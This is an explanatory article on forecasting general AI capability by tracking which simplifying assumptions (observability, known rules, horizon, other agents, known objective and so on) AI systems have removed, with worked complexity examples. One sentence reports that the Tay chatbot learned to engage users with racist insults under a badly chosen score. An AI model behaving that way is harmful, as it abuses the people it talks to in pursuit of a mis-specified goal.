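# Forecasting general AI capability by tracking which simplifying assumptions have been removed

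## What is the idea of forecasting AI by removed assumptions?

Forecasting AI by removed assumptions is a way of judging how close artificial intelligence (AI) systems are to general capability, meaning competence across the wide range of situations that people deal with. Researchers have usually had their first successes on problems with simplifying features. A chess program, for example, has access to the whole board, has the rules built in, and plays a game that ends after a hundred moves or so. A forecaster using this approach tracks which simplifying features AI systems can now do without and which they still need.

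The idea comes from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the standard AI textbook. He described it in two recorded conversations, *Long-Term Future of Artificial Intelligence* (Lex Fridman Podcast, December 2018) and *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations, Benefits, and Possible Existential Threat* (Future of Life Institute, 2020). Neither Russell nor anyone else has published it as a finished forecasting method, so anyone using it to forecast has to work out some of the method themselves.

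A simplifying assumption here is a feature of a task that makes it easier than the real-world problem it represents. An AI system removes (or relaxes) the assumption when it performs well on tasks that lack the feature, provided nobody has reintroduced the feature in some other way. For example, a poker program that secretly receives its opponent's cards has not removed the assumption that all cards are visible, even if it plays well.

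### Agents, states and rewards

The vocabulary comes from Russell and Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence* (1995), which describes an agent as something that receives information from an environment through sensors and acts on that environment. The book adds a performance measure, a criterion for how well the agent is doing.

A taxi that drives itself to the airport is an agent. Russell (2019), in *Human Compatible*, a book for general readers, imagines one with eight cameras running at thirty frames a second. Its actions are the signals it sends to the steering wheel, brakes and accelerator twenty times a second. The environment is everything the taxi has to deal with, including roads, weather, traffic and the passenger. The state is everything about the situation at a given moment that affects what happens next, such as the taxi's speed, the ice around the next bend and whether the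 driver ahead means to turn. The cameras provide observations, which may miss parts of the state, such as the ice.

The reward is a number that scores how well things are going. For the taxi, it might combine a bonus for arriving before the flight leaves, small deductions for fuel and jolts, and an enormous one for a collision. The agent has to choose actions that give the highest total reward, averaged over the ways the trip might turn out.

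### The Go board and the household

Go is a board game in which two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 361 points, each trying to control more territory than the other. It is hard for people, but four assumptions make it far easier for a machine than a task like running a household.

Full observability means that the agent observes everything about the situation that matters to its choice. Both Go players can see every stone, and nothing off the board affects the best move. Someone running a household has only partial observability. A pipe may be leaking behind the wall, or someone else may have spent money from the joint account that afternoon. A person can infer some of these things from clues gathered over time. Engineers call this state estimation, and it is a difficult problem in its own right.

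The next simplifying assumption is that the rules are known. AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, had one hand-written routine that generated every legal move and another that determined whether a game was won. An agent faces unknown rules when it has to learn how its actions change the environment. Parents, for example, find out how a later bedtime affects a four-year-old by trying it.

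Unknown rules are easy to confuse with hidden information. In study notes on Russell and Norvig's textbook, Alex illustrates the difference with two games. A solitaire player knows the rules but cannot see all the cards, while someone playing a new computer game may see the whole map but not know what the buttons do.

The planning horizon is the number of steps ahead that an agent must consider when making a choice. In Go, it ends with the game, after a couple of hundred moves, while a household's decisions about mortgages and schools play out over decades.

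The last assumption is that there are no other agents, meaning people or programs with goals of their own who respond to what the AI does. Finding the shortest route on a map satisfies this assumption. Go does not, but it has only one opponent, who waits for a turn and whose aim everybody knows. As Russell remarked on the Lex Fridman Podcast, a chess player always knows that the opponent is trying to win, whereas a driver has to guess whether the driver in front is about to turn left, has forgotten about the turn signal, or is drunk. Household work is more like driving than chess in this respect, since children bargain and plumbers have other customers.

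This list of four is a reconstruction. Russell named visibility, known rules and timescale in both interviews. The fourth item, other agents, comes from a longer list of problem characteristics in *Human Compatible*.

### What Russell said

Russell (2017), in *3 principles for creating safer AI*, said that the real world is bigger than the Go board and much less visible, but "is still a decision problem". On the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2018, he said that chess programs threatened nobody because chess differs from the world in so many ways. He still considered them a step forward, because the field progresses by "removing one by one these assumptions that make problems easy".

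His example was observability. Without that assumption, the machine needs a different and much more complicated design to keep track of things it cannot see and estimate what they are doing. He thought such assumptions were already being removed, as algorithms were beginning to handle uncertainty, partial observability and longer timescales. He added that each step "sort of magnifies by a thousand" the range of things AI systems can do.

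He did not explain where the thousand came from, and it is hard to see how anyone could derive it, because nobody has a count of the things AI systems can do. Forecasts should therefore not rest on it. Taken literally, four removals would each multiply the range by a thousand, for a total factor of a trillion. The remark makes more sense as a guess that removals compound. For example, a system that can handle both hidden information and unknown rules can take on tasks that neither ability would make possible by itself.

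The 2020 version came out of an argument between Russell and the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker. Pinker had told the Future of Life Institute podcast that he found the concept of superintelligence obscure, partly because he saw no single scale of intelligence running from squirrels to humans and beyond. Russell agreed that there is no such scale but replied that there does not have to be one. He suggested that generality can be understood more concretely by starting with a kind of decision that machines already make very well, identifying how the problem is restricted, then relaxing those restrictions and working out how to keep the decisions just as good, and superhuman if they already were.

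Russell said that once researchers have mastered Go, they try to extract the general lesson and then drop one of the basic assumptions about the nature of the problem, rather than move on to a variant of Go or to chess with three queens. If they dropped all the assumptions he had listed, "and probably a couple more", they would be getting towards systems that could outdo humans in the real world, for instance as generals or chief executives. He called this outcome "conceivable" and said he was not necessarily calling it plausible. He was answering a sceptic about whether superhuman AI made sense at all, so a forecaster who borrows the argument needs it to support a stronger claim than he made.

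Russell dismisses talk of a rising "machine IQ" for the same reason. AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, beat the best programs at Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess), but it worked only on two-player games with discrete moves, a visible board and known rules. A list of these assumptions shows the limits of its ability, which a single score would hide.

### Two hundred moves and a trillion steps

Russell shows how far Go is from ordinary life by counting actions. A game of Go offers a couple of hundred legal moves at each turn and lasts a couple of hundred turns. A person has about 600 muscles and can in principle actuate each about ten times a second, or 6,000 actuations a second in total, although Russell told the Future of Life Institute that the brain probably cannot keep that up. At that rate, a five-year PhD, which lasts about 158 million seconds, would involve roughly 950 billion actuations.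 Russell gives the round figure of a trillion motor steps.

Russell had been making this calculation for years. The title of his seminar *Life, play and win in 20 trillion moves* (Russell, 2010) gives the total for a whole life. *Life* (Russell, 2012), the slides of a later talk, derives it from a hundred years, 640 muscles and ten actuations a second.

The trillion combines the number of moments in the PhD with the number of muscles moving at each one. Six hundred muscles moving at the same instant are one step with many parts, so if steps are moments of decision, the PhD has a horizon of about 1.6 billion steps, each a tenth of a second long. That is still about eight million times the length of a game of Go. The rest of the difference is in the number of options at each step. Even if a muscle could only be on or off, 600 of them would allow 2⁶⁰⁰ settings, about 10¹⁸⁰, every tenth of a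 second, compared with two hundred options per move in Go.

The count also depends on how finely one divides the task, so a long horizon reflects both the task itself and the level of detail in its description. Russell estimates that a taxi ride to the airport takes hundreds of thousands of decision cycles if the taxi decides a hundred times a second. The same ride might have thirty if it is described one junction at a time.

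Russell said in both interviews that people do not plan at the level of muscles. A new PhD student has not committed to any particular finger movement, but is still reasoning about a period that will eventually include a trillion of them. Hierarchy makes this manageable. In the slides, Russell counts a trip to a conference as one decision covering about three billion actions, and concludes that plans need detail for the near future but can stay abstract for the distant future. Language helps because a phrase like "doing a PhD" comes with smaller pieces, such as taking a course or reading a book. Russell told the Future of Life Institute that without such a vocabulary, nobody could form a long plan with any chance of success.

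Planning without good abstractions breaks down long before a trillion steps. In one experiment in Russell's slides, a program had to rearrange blocks in a simulated warehouse of five by eight squares, which took 90 steps. Planners that lacked descriptions of what their high-level actions could achieve had not finished after 10,000 seconds. It seems, then, that a machine can do without the short-horizon assumption by finding the right level of detail to think at. It does not need to look a trillion moves ahead, which people cannot do either.

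### Research, order and dates

The idea combines claims about how AI research proceeds, the order in which machines become able to do tasks, and when they become able to do them. These three claims need different evidence, and Russell does not endorse them equally.

Russell plainly asserts the claim about research, but his book qualifies what he said in interviews. He writes that progress towards generality happens when researchers find methods that need "fewer and weaker assumptions", but also when they find methods that solve harder problems of the same type. The move from chess to Go was of the second kind. It shows that a spectacular result can leave every assumption in place, since both games have a visible board, known rules and one opponent. Russell recalled on the Lex Fridman Podcast that researchers had expected Go to force them to find a way of splitting the board into loosely connected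 parts, much as people handle work, shopping and home life. Such a method would have been new and useful far beyond Go. Instead, AlphaGo turned out to be not so different in design from Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer of the 1990s, which he found "a little bit disappointing".

*Human Compatible* only suggests the claim about order. It ranks board games as easy, the video game StarCraft as quite a bit harder, and running a government or teaching molecular biology as much harder still, and the tasks get harder as assumptions are removed. A forecaster can make the rule exact by recording which of the four assumptions hold for each task, which gives sixteen possible combinations. If two tasks are otherwise alike, but the first keeps every assumption that the second keeps and at least one more, machines should master the first task sooner.

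The prediction applies only to problems that are otherwise alike. A tiny puzzle with hidden information may well be solved before a huge one with everything in view. The method also can't predict whether solitaire or the unfamiliar computer game will be solved first, because each has a difficulty the other lacks. Success on four separate problems doesn't show that AI can manage a household, which combines their difficulties. In 2019 Russell wrote that the field had tools for each difficult characteristic separately but no general method for all of them together. A forecaster therefore has to track which combinations of difficulties AI can handle.

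Russell does not use the removed assumptions to predict when general-purpose AI will arrive. He told the Future of Life Institute that the missing breakthroughs would probably come, but that "the timescale is very hard to say", and in *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) again described these breakthroughs as much harder to predict than the next decade's developments. His favourite warning is that in September 1933 Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of power from atoms as moonshine, and Leo Szilard read about it in the newspaper the next morning, went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Russell has given rough guesses about when superhuman AI might arrive, but he did not work them out from the number of assumptions left. To do that, a forecaster would need to know when the earlier assumptions were removed and have some reason to expect the remaining ones to be removed at a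 similar pace.

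## Which assumptions are counted, and when does one count as removed?

Russell expected his list of assumptions to need a couple more items. Researchers in several branches of AI have drawn up longer lists, mostly to teach students or to sort algorithms. The choice of list matters to a forecaster because the forecast will leave out any obstacle missing from the list.

### The published lists

Russell and Norvig's textbook sorts environments by seven properties. An environment may be fully or partially observable, contain one agent or several, and follow known or unknown rules. It is deterministic if the current state and the agent's action determine what happens next, and stochastic if chance plays a part. It is sequential if a decision can affect later ones, and episodic if it can't, as when a machine inspects parts on a conveyor belt. It is static if it stays the same while the agent thinks,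 and dynamic if it can change. States and actions may be discrete, like chess moves, or continuous, like the angle of a steering wheel. The book rates taxi driving as hard on every property except unknown rules, which a driver can also face when renting a car in a country with unfamiliar traffic laws.

This list barely distinguishes between tasks of different lengths, although Russell stressed timescales in his interviews. For example, a game of Go and a five-year PhD both count as "sequential".

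Poole and Mackworth (2006), in *Dimensions of Complexity of Intelligent Agents*, come closer to his argument. They describe much of the history of AI as starting from the simplest case and adding complexity along one dimension at a time. They name nine dimensions, five of which cover much the same ground as the textbook: sensing, the effects of actions, the number of agents, whether the agent is given its knowledge or has to learn it, and the planning horizon. Their horizon has four values, ranging from problems that don't involve time to planning that goes on forever. A sixth dimension separates simple goals, such as fetching someone a coffee, from conflicting preferences, such as a doctor's concerns about a patient's suffering, life expectancy and costs.

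The other three are modularity (whether the agent reasons at one level of detail or several), representation (whether it reasons about whole states, their features, or individual things and their relations) and limits on computing. These describe the agent's design more than its task. Poole and Mackworth hope all three will simplify reasoning, which makes them ways of coping with a hard task. A forecaster who tracks features of tasks can leave them out, except for time pressure, which the textbook covers by distinguishing static from dynamic environments.

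Poole and Mackworth deliberately leave out a dimension for discrete versus continuous. In their view, treating the world as entirely one or the other is a simplification, and an intelligent agent needs both kinds of variable. For example, a traveller's balance is continuous, while whether the traveller is in Perth is discrete. They are right that neither case is the harder one. But the assumption that all the quantities in a task are of one kind is still worth tracking, and it holds for Go but not for housework.

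The strictest list comes from automated planning, the branch of AI that works out sequences of actions in advance. Nau and Ghallab, in *Measuring the Performance of Automated Planning Systems* (2004), define "classical" planning by eight assumptions. The world has a finite number of states, is fully observable, is deterministic and changes only when the agent acts. The goal is only to reach certain states, the plan is a plain sequence of actions, actions take no time, and the planner ignores anything that happens while it is planning. Ghallab, Nau and Traverso (2024), in *Acting, Planning, and Learning*, doubt that any real environment satisfies all eight. For example, a classical plan treats opening a door as one action, after which the door is open, but a robot has to identify the type of door, move close to the knob, grasp it, turn it and pull, while monitoring how the door responds.

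Neither planning list includes the assumption that the rules are known, because a classical planner always starts with a description of what each action does. The 2024 list excludes other agents only as part of the assumption that nothing changes unless the planner's own agent acts.

*Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2018) covers other agents much more closely. It surveys methods for predicting what other agents will do and tabulates the assumptions behind them. These concern whether the other agent ever acts at random, whether its behaviour changes over time, whether the modeller knows what its decisions depend on, whether several agents choose independently, whether their goals conflict, and what the modeller can observe. In chess, the modeller sees the board and every move. In poker, it can't see the other players' cards. In robot soccer, it may not see the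 actions themselves, so it has to infer a pass from the movement of the ball. A program that copes with a chess opponent has therefore dealt with only a mild version of the problem of modelling other agents.

All of these authors include observability and distinguish in some way between certain and uncertain behaviour. They disagree on most other things, largely because they work on different problems. None of them measures the planning horizon in steps or asks how the agent gets its practice.

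### Assumptions that are easy to miss

Russell's interview list leaves out one assumption that he discusses in *If We Succeed*. In the 1980s, he writes, AI researchers accepted that machines would be uncertain about the state of the world and the effects of their actions, but still assumed that machines knew the objective perfectly. That assumption may suit puzzles and games, but a system that recommends medical treatment cannot know at the outset what the patient, the family, the doctors and the insurer each want. Russell wants researchers to go through every area of AI and remove the assumption of a fixed, known objective.

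An unknown objective is different from a complicated one, such as a doctor's trade-offs, which could still be written down in full. It is also more than an ordinary gamble because, as Russell points out, averaging over possible objectives works only when the machine cannot get further evidence about the true one. Suppose a household robot finds a chipped mug. Throwing it out gains 2 points if the owner considers it rubbish and loses 10 if it was a present from a grandmother, while leaving it alone scores 0 either way. If the robot thinks there is an 80% chance that the mug is rubbish, throwing it out is worth 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 10 = −0.4 points on average, so the robot should leave it. A robot that can never learn more loses nothing by treating this average as its objective. But if asking the owner loses only 0.1 points, a robot that asks and throws the mug out only if the owner agrees can expect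 0.8 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.5 points.

Dropping this assumption tends to bring in other difficulties. Russell's basic model has two agents, a human who knows what counts as success and a robot that does not. The robot has to work it out from what the human says and does, which is unreliable evidence of what the human wants. A machine that saw someone blunder in a chess game and assumed the person was perfectly rational might conclude that the person wanted to lose.

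Other hidden assumptions concern how a system practices. Quanta Magazine's *Why Artificial Intelligence Like AlphaZero Has Trouble With the Real World* (2018) describes how game programs learned by self-play, or playing against copies of themselves. Chelsea Finn, then a doctoral student working on robot arms, told the magazine that all these results came from settings "where you can perfectly simulate the world". She said simulators could teach a robot arm basic physics, but not the details of touch needed to screw on a bottle cap.

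A simulated game actually provides four conveniences, which can come apart:

- A fast, accurate simulator lets the program try things out without touching the real world.
- Free resets put everything back after a mistake. A robot can have these without a simulator if someone restacks the blocks each time.
- Unlimited practice allows millions of attempts at the same task.
- An automatic score rates each attempt without human judgment. AlphaZero's was plus one for a win, zero for a draw and minus one for a loss.

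An automatic score can also measure the wrong thing. In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot whose objective was to engage people, and took it offline within a day because it had learned to engage them with racist insults.

A forecaster should record separately which of these simplifying assumptions held during training and which held during the final test. If a robot trains in simulated kitchens and then copes with real ones, an imperfect simulator was evidently good enough, but the robot has not shown that it could learn without one. Some evaluators already look beyond the textbook properties. For example, the research organisation METR marks its test tasks for sixteen "messiness factors".

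### A test for "removed"

No accepted standard determines when an AI system has removed an assumption. Nau and Ghallab come closest. They propose judging a planning program by which assumptions it can do without, how much hand-supplied knowledge it needs in each subject area, and how large a problem it can solve in reasonable time. The test below borrows from them, but the combination is a reconstruction. An assumption counts as removed when:

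1. an AI system reaches a stated level of performance on tasks that lack the feature;
2. nobody has restored the feature through the system's interface or supporting software;
3. the system succeeds across a class of tasks, not just on one;
4. the record shows which other assumptions were absent for the same system at the same time.

A claim that an assumption has been removed has to specify the level of performance, because any program can act under hidden information if it is allowed to act badly. In bridge, players cannot see their opponents' cards. According to Nau and Ghallab, bridge programs in 2004 were better than the average human player but worse than the best. They had therefore removed the assumption of full observability at an ordinary human level but not a superhuman one. Ordinary human performance is more relevant to automating jobs, while superhuman performance is closer to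 what Russell had in mind when he talked about generals and chief executives.

The ban on restoring the feature is needed because engineers have good reasons to restore it. *Designing Agents*, a section of an online AI textbook, points out that people can engineer many environments to make them simpler for agents. Putting a barcode on every mug and shelf is a sensible way to run a warehouse, but a robot that depends on the barcodes has not learned to cope without them. The harness around a language model, which is the software that supplies tools, memory or processed observations, can also simplify the environment. For example, if a harness turns a video game's screen into a list of every object and its position, the model doesn't have to identify and locate the objects itself.

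Human advice can have a similar effect. At the 2002 International Planning Competition, programs that received detailed instructions for solving problems in each subject area were several orders of magnitude faster than the rest. Nau and Ghallab note that people had to write new instructions for every new area. Anyone who looked only at the scores would have credited the programs with some knowledge that people had supplied.

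A reasonable rule is to allow any aid that would be available in the real task, rather than ban all aids, since people use notebooks and maps too. For example, a robot may keep its own notes about which cupboard holds the plates, but nobody may write them for it before it arrives.

Requiring success on a class of tasks guards against lucky fits between a program and a single problem. In the competition, some planners did well on classical problems and poorly, if they ran at all, on problems that relaxed a few assumptions. The planner IxTeT performed poorly in the competition but worked well for planning robot motion, which most of its rivals could not have attempted. Katz, Kokel and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that research on planning with language models should adopt the rigour of older planning research, whose programs can solve unseen problems. For forecasting, this means naming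 the class in advance, such as "kitchens in the homes of fifty strangers", and testing on members of it that were not used in development.

The condition about other assumptions is there because removing each assumption separately doesn't show that one system can do without all of them together. Poole and Mackworth argue that a really intelligent agent must handle the complex case in every dimension at once, although researchers have typically studied the dimensions separately. A claim that an assumption has been removed should therefore name the system and list every other complication its task left out.

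### Chess and an unfamiliar kitchen

The table applies the combined list to two tasks. In one, a program plays chess. In the other, a robot spends an hour tidying a kitchen it has never seen, in an empty house.

| Assumption | Chess | Unfamiliar kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Everything relevant is visible | Kept | Dropped: the cupboards are shut |
| The rules are known | Kept | Partly kept: plates break as usual, but the dishwasher's buttons are new |
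| Actions have certain outcomes | Kept | Dropped: a wet glass may slip |
| The horizon is short | Kept: a hundred moves or so | Dropped: 36,000 movements, at ten a second |
| There are no other agents | Dropped: one opponent, with a known aim | Kept |
| The world waits | Kept, apart from the clock | Partly kept: a sink can overflow |
| All quantities are of one kind | Kept | Dropped: grip is continuous, but a mug is either in the cupboard or not |
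| The objective is known | Kept | Dropped: only the owner knows what is rubbish |
| A fast, accurate simulator exists | Kept | Dropped |
| Resets are free | Kept | Dropped: a broken glass stays broken |
| Practice is unlimited | Kept | Dropped: nobody can rehearse in this kitchen |
| Scoring is automatic | Kept | Dropped: someone has to look |

Some of these entries are debatable. If each chore counts as one step, the hour might have a horizon of only fifty steps. If the robot can phone the owner about the chipped mug, the owner is a second agent. Russell and Norvig raise similar doubts about the classifications in their textbook. They classify medical diagnosis as a single-agent task because a disease is not an agent, but add that a real diagnostic system might also have to deal with uncooperative patients and sceptical staff.

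### Why compare sets instead of counting

Eleven of the twelve assumptions hold in chess, while only one fully holds in the kitchen. These counts partly reflect how someone chose to write the list, so treating them as scores would be misleading. Nau and Ghallab used eight assumptions to define classical planning in 2004. Twenty years later, Ghallab and colleagues described much the same kind of problem with four, because they combined some assumptions and moved others into the definition of a plan. A program that relied on all of these assumptions would have eight left to remove on the first list but four on the second.

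Assumptions can also hold to different degrees. A chess clock creates a little time pressure, and an overflowing sink creates more. Makers of driverless cars publish the conditions they designed a car for, called its operational design domain, which can range from a few sunny streets to most of a country. Poole and Mackworth (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence 3e, Lecture 1.2*, note that every agent relies on some mixture of prior knowledge and learning, so no system can face rules that are unknown in every respect.

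Another problem is that the assumptions interact. If each action has only one possible outcome, a planner that sees the whole situation at the start can predict the rest. Hiding the situation from it after that makes the task harder only if outcomes are also random. Some difficulties also overlap. Poole and Mackworth point out that one can redescribe any chance event as a deterministic event that depends on something hidden, so counting hidden information and random outcomes separately may count one difficulty twice.

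How much an assumption matters can vary for the same reason. A chess program can handle its opponent by searching for the best reply to each move. When players move simultaneously or hide information, an opponent can exploit a predictable strategy, such as always playing rock in rock-paper-scissors. The list covers both cases with a single entry, "other agents". Poole and Mackworth consider partial observability the most troublesome dimension because it complicates both long horizons and dealings with other agents.

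The ranking rule for the original four assumptions compares the sets of assumptions that two tasks keep, so it doesn't require weights. The same rule can be used with a longer list, where task A ranks as easier than task B only if A keeps every assumption that B keeps and at least one more. Where assumptions come in degrees, A must be at least as easy as B on every assumption and easier on at least one.

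The justification is that the simpler problem is usually a special case of the harder one. For example, a fully visible problem is one that allows hidden information but happens to have none. Russell similarly calls the standard approach to AI an extreme special case of his own, applicable when people can specify their objectives completely. A method that really works for the general problem must also work for the special case, whatever weight each assumption is given, but a method that works for the special case may fail on the general problem.

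This rule can't rank chess against the empty kitchen, because chess has an opponent and the kitchen has nobody. Ranking them would require a weight for opponents, even though chess is easier on most of the other counts. If the family comes home and starts making lunch, the kitchen loses its one advantage and chess ranks as easier. The rule also ranks chess as easier than robot soccer, based on lecture slides from the University of Washington that classify both as sequential tasks with several agents, but only robot soccer as dynamic, stochastic, partially observable and continuous.

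Because the rule is this cautious, it leaves many pairs of tasks unranked, and the unranked share grows as the list of assumptions gets longer. Four yes-or-no assumptions have sixteen combinations, which form 120 pairs, and the rule can rank 65 of them. Twelve assumptions have 4,096 combinations, and the rule can rank only about 6% of the pairs. The share should be somewhat higher for real tasks, since difficulties tend to occur together, but a forecaster who wants a complete list of assumptions will often be unable to say which of two tasks comes first.

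One way around this is to compare versions of a single task. A tester could send the same robot into similar unfamiliar kitchens, some with labels on the cupboards and some without, and keep everything else the same. The difference in success rate would show how much the robot still depends on the labels.

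## How much harder does a problem become when an assumption is removed?

Computer scientists can write two mathematical models of a task that differ in one assumption, then work out how much more computation or practice the harder version needs. The results are exact, but most describe the hardest problems that fit each model, and many real tasks are easier.

### When the agent sees the state

The standard model of step-by-step choice is the Markov decision process (MDP). Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, define it by four parts:

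- S is a finite set of states.
- A is a finite set of actions.
- T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′.
- R(s, a) is the expected reward for taking action a in state s.

"Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and action, so the agent gains nothing by remembering how it got there. Outcomes may be random, but the agent always knows which state it is in.

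A policy is a rule for choosing an action in every state, and the best policy has the highest expected total reward. If the horizon is finite, the total covers a fixed number of steps. If it is infinite, modellers usually keep the total finite by multiplying a reward t steps away by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1.

One can find the best policy by working backwards. With one step left, the best action is the one with the highest immediate reward. With t steps left, the value of a state is

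V_t(s) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s, a, s′) V_{t−1}(s′) ],

where the sum runs over all possible next states. The previous round of the calculation has already supplied the values on the right, so each additional step adds the same amount of work.

### The tiger behind the door

A partially observable MDP, or POMDP, adds two parts: a set of observations and a function O(s′, a, o), the probability of observing o when action a has led to state s′. The agent no longer sees the state. Instead it can keep a belief state b, which assigns a probability to every state. After taking action a and observing o, it updates the belief by Bayes' rule:

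b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) Σ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / Pr(o | a, b).

The sum gives the probability of reaching s′ before the agent takes the observation into account. Multiplying by O gives more weight to states that make the observation likely, and the denominator makes the new probabilities add up to one. The belief contains everything in the agent's history that is relevant to its next choice.

Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate this with an agent facing two closed doors. One hides a tiger and the other a prize. Opening the prize door earns 10 points and opening the tiger's door loses 100. The agent can also listen, which loses 1 point and identifies the correct side 85% of the time. After the agent opens a door, the tiger moves to a random side and a new round begins.

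At the start, each side has a probability of 0.5, so opening a door is worth (10 − 100)/2 = −45 points on average. Suppose the agent listens and hears the tiger on the left. The probability that it is there becomes

0.85 × 0.5 / (0.85 × 0.5 + 0.15 × 0.5) = 0.85.

Opening the right-hand door is still a bad bet, worth 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5 points. If the agent listens again and hears the tiger on the left again, the probability rises to

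0.85 × 0.85 / (0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15) ≈ 0.97,

and opening the right-hand door is now worth about 6.7 points. If the second sound had come from the right, the belief would have gone back to 0.5.

The best long-run plan is to listen until the agent has heard the tiger two more times on one side than on the other. This takes an average of about 2.7 listens a round and nets about 4 points. Listening is worth the points it loses because it changes what the agent does next, even though it doesn't move the tiger or win a prize. An agent that could see the tiger would never need to listen and would score 10 points every round.

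Less reliable hearing makes the agent's job harder. If listening is right only 65% of the time, the best plan is to keep listening until one answer has come up five more times than the other, which takes about 15 listens a round.

Planning also becomes harder, because a plan must specify an action for every series of sounds the agent might hear. With three actions and two possible sounds, a four-step plan has 15 decision points, which allows 3¹⁵ plans, or about 14 million. A ten-step plan has 1,023 decision points, which allows about 10⁴⁸⁸ plans. If the agent could see the tiger, it could plan ten steps by working backwards and evaluating three actions in each of two states at each step, for a total of 60 evaluations.

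Many plans are never the best choice for any belief, so a planner can discard them early. But the exact method that Kaelbling and colleagues introduced still became impractical for problems with more than about 15 states and 15 observations.

### Complexity classes

Complexity theory classifies problems by how quickly the work needed to solve them grows with their size, n. Polynomial growth follows a fixed power of n, such as n², while exponential growth follows something like 2ⁿ. When n is 50, n² is 2,500 and 2ⁿ is about 10¹⁵.

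The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. For problems in NP, a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, although finding one may take much longer. PSPACE contains the problems that need only a polynomial amount of memory, however long they take. For NEXP, even checking a proposed solution may take exponential time. A problem is "complete" for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it.

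Of the complexity classes P, NP, PSPACE and NEXP, each contains the ones before it. Most theorists believe that P, NP and PSPACE are all different, but this was unproved when *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* summarised the subject. P is, however, provably smaller than NEXP. Undecidable problems lie outside all these classes, and no algorithm can answer them correctly in every case.

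To turn planning into a yes-or-no problem, theorists ask whether any policy has an expected total reward of at least some threshold K.

### Hidden information

Markov decision processes (MDPs) become slightly harder to solve when we drop the assumption that every action has a certain outcome. *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1987) proved that MDPs are P-complete, so they can be solved in polynomial time, whether the horizon is finite or infinite. If outcomes are certain, a computer with many processors can solve them very fast by dividing up the work, but this is probably impossible if outcomes are random.

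Hiding the state increases the difficulty much more. The same paper proved that the partially observed version is PSPACE-complete for finite horizons, and Bernstein and colleagues state the result for horizons shorter than the number of states. Even with unlimited computing beforehand, an agent probably can't carry out the best policy with polynomial time and memory.

Hiding more information from an agent does not always make planning harder. If the agent observes nothing, the problem is only NP-complete, because its plan is a list of actions with no branches for different observations. A blind agent will still usually score worse than one that can see a little. Full visibility and complete blindness are both special cases of partial observability, so neither can be harder than the general problem.

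Madani, Hanks and Condon proved in *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems* that planning is undecidable for agents that have only probabilistic information about the state and act over an infinite or indefinite period. This means no program can always determine whether such an agent has a policy that is good enough.

This undecidability matters less when future rewards are discounted. In the tiger problem with γ = 0.95, everything after the first 200 steps can change the total by at most 0.07 points. A planner can therefore get arbitrarily close to the best total by looking far enough ahead. It fails to settle the yes-or-no question only when the best total exactly equals the threshold. Without discounting, there is no point after which rewards can be safely ignored, and even approximate versions of the problem are undecidable.

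### Several agents

Adding other agents doesn't necessarily make a problem much harder if every agent can see everything. According to *The Computational Complexity of Portal and Other 3D Video Games* (2016), team games with perfect information tend to reduce to games for one or two players. For example, three cooperating robots that share all their information can act as one robot with three bodies.

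Robots that cannot share their information face a much harder problem. In a decentralised POMDP, agents work for the same reward, but each has to choose its actions using only its own past observations, as soccer robots with a poor radio link do. Bernstein and colleagues proved that this problem is NEXP-complete for any number of agents from two upwards, provided the horizon is shorter than the number of states. This means that no polynomial-time algorithm can solve every case, whether or not any unproved conjecture about complexity classes is true.

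The result holds even if the agents' combined observations would reveal the whole state. The problem is hard because each agent must guess what the others have seen and how they will react to it.

Adding an opponent makes the problem harder still. *Characterizing the Decidability of Finite State Automata Team Games with Communication* (Coulombe and Lynch, 2022) studies a game in which two teammates play against one adversary. The players take turns feeding bits into a machine with a finite number of states, and each side tries to bring it to a winning state. The adversary sees everything, while each teammate sees only part of what the adversary does and none of the other teammate's moves. Whether the team can force a win is undecidable, even though the machine is finite, because the game has no time limit and a strategy can depend on everything a player has learned so far.

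Coulombe and Lynch then let the teammates talk. Each teammate's moves carry one bit per round, and the game remains undecidable if each can send the other less than that on average. It becomes decidable once both can fully report their moves. A small change in communication can therefore matter more than the number of players, so a forecaster should also record what the agents can see and tell each other.

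### The combination lock

In the models so far, the planner knows the rules. When an agent has to discover them, the main added requirement is usually practice. A combination lock illustrates why long horizons can require much more practice.

Suppose a lock has two buttons and opens only after one particular sequence of H presses. It doesn't show whether any press was right until the sequence is complete. Someone pressing at random has a 1 in 2ᴴ chance on each try, so opening the lock takes 2ᴴ tries on average, which is 8 for three presses and about a million for twenty. A lock with 100 presses would take about 40 trillion years at a billion tries a second. With a thousand times more computing power, the same search time would cover a sequence only about ten presses longer.

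Neither unknown rules nor a long horizon is a serious difficulty by itself. Anyone with the lock's wiring diagram can read off the 100 presses, and anyone can open a three-press lock without a diagram. The number of attempts needed becomes enormous when a problem has both difficulties and gives no sign of progress along the way.

A better search method does not help if a lock gives no hints about its code. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) proved in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* that, for some deterministic problems with A actions and a horizon of T steps, every learning algorithm needs about T × Aᵀ/2 steps to have an even chance of finding the best policy. For a two-button lock with a twenty-press code, that is about 10 million presses.

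Hints can greatly reduce the number of presses needed. Suppose a display shows either how many presses have been right so far or that the lock has jammed until the next try. The lock then has 22 visible states: 0 to 19 correct presses, open, and jammed. Laidlaw and colleagues cite an algorithm that explores systematically and needs at most S × A × T steps, where S is the number of states, which is 22 × 2 × 20 = 880 presses here. An agent that ignored the display and pressed at random would still need about a million tries.

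### Long tasks require knowledge of the rules

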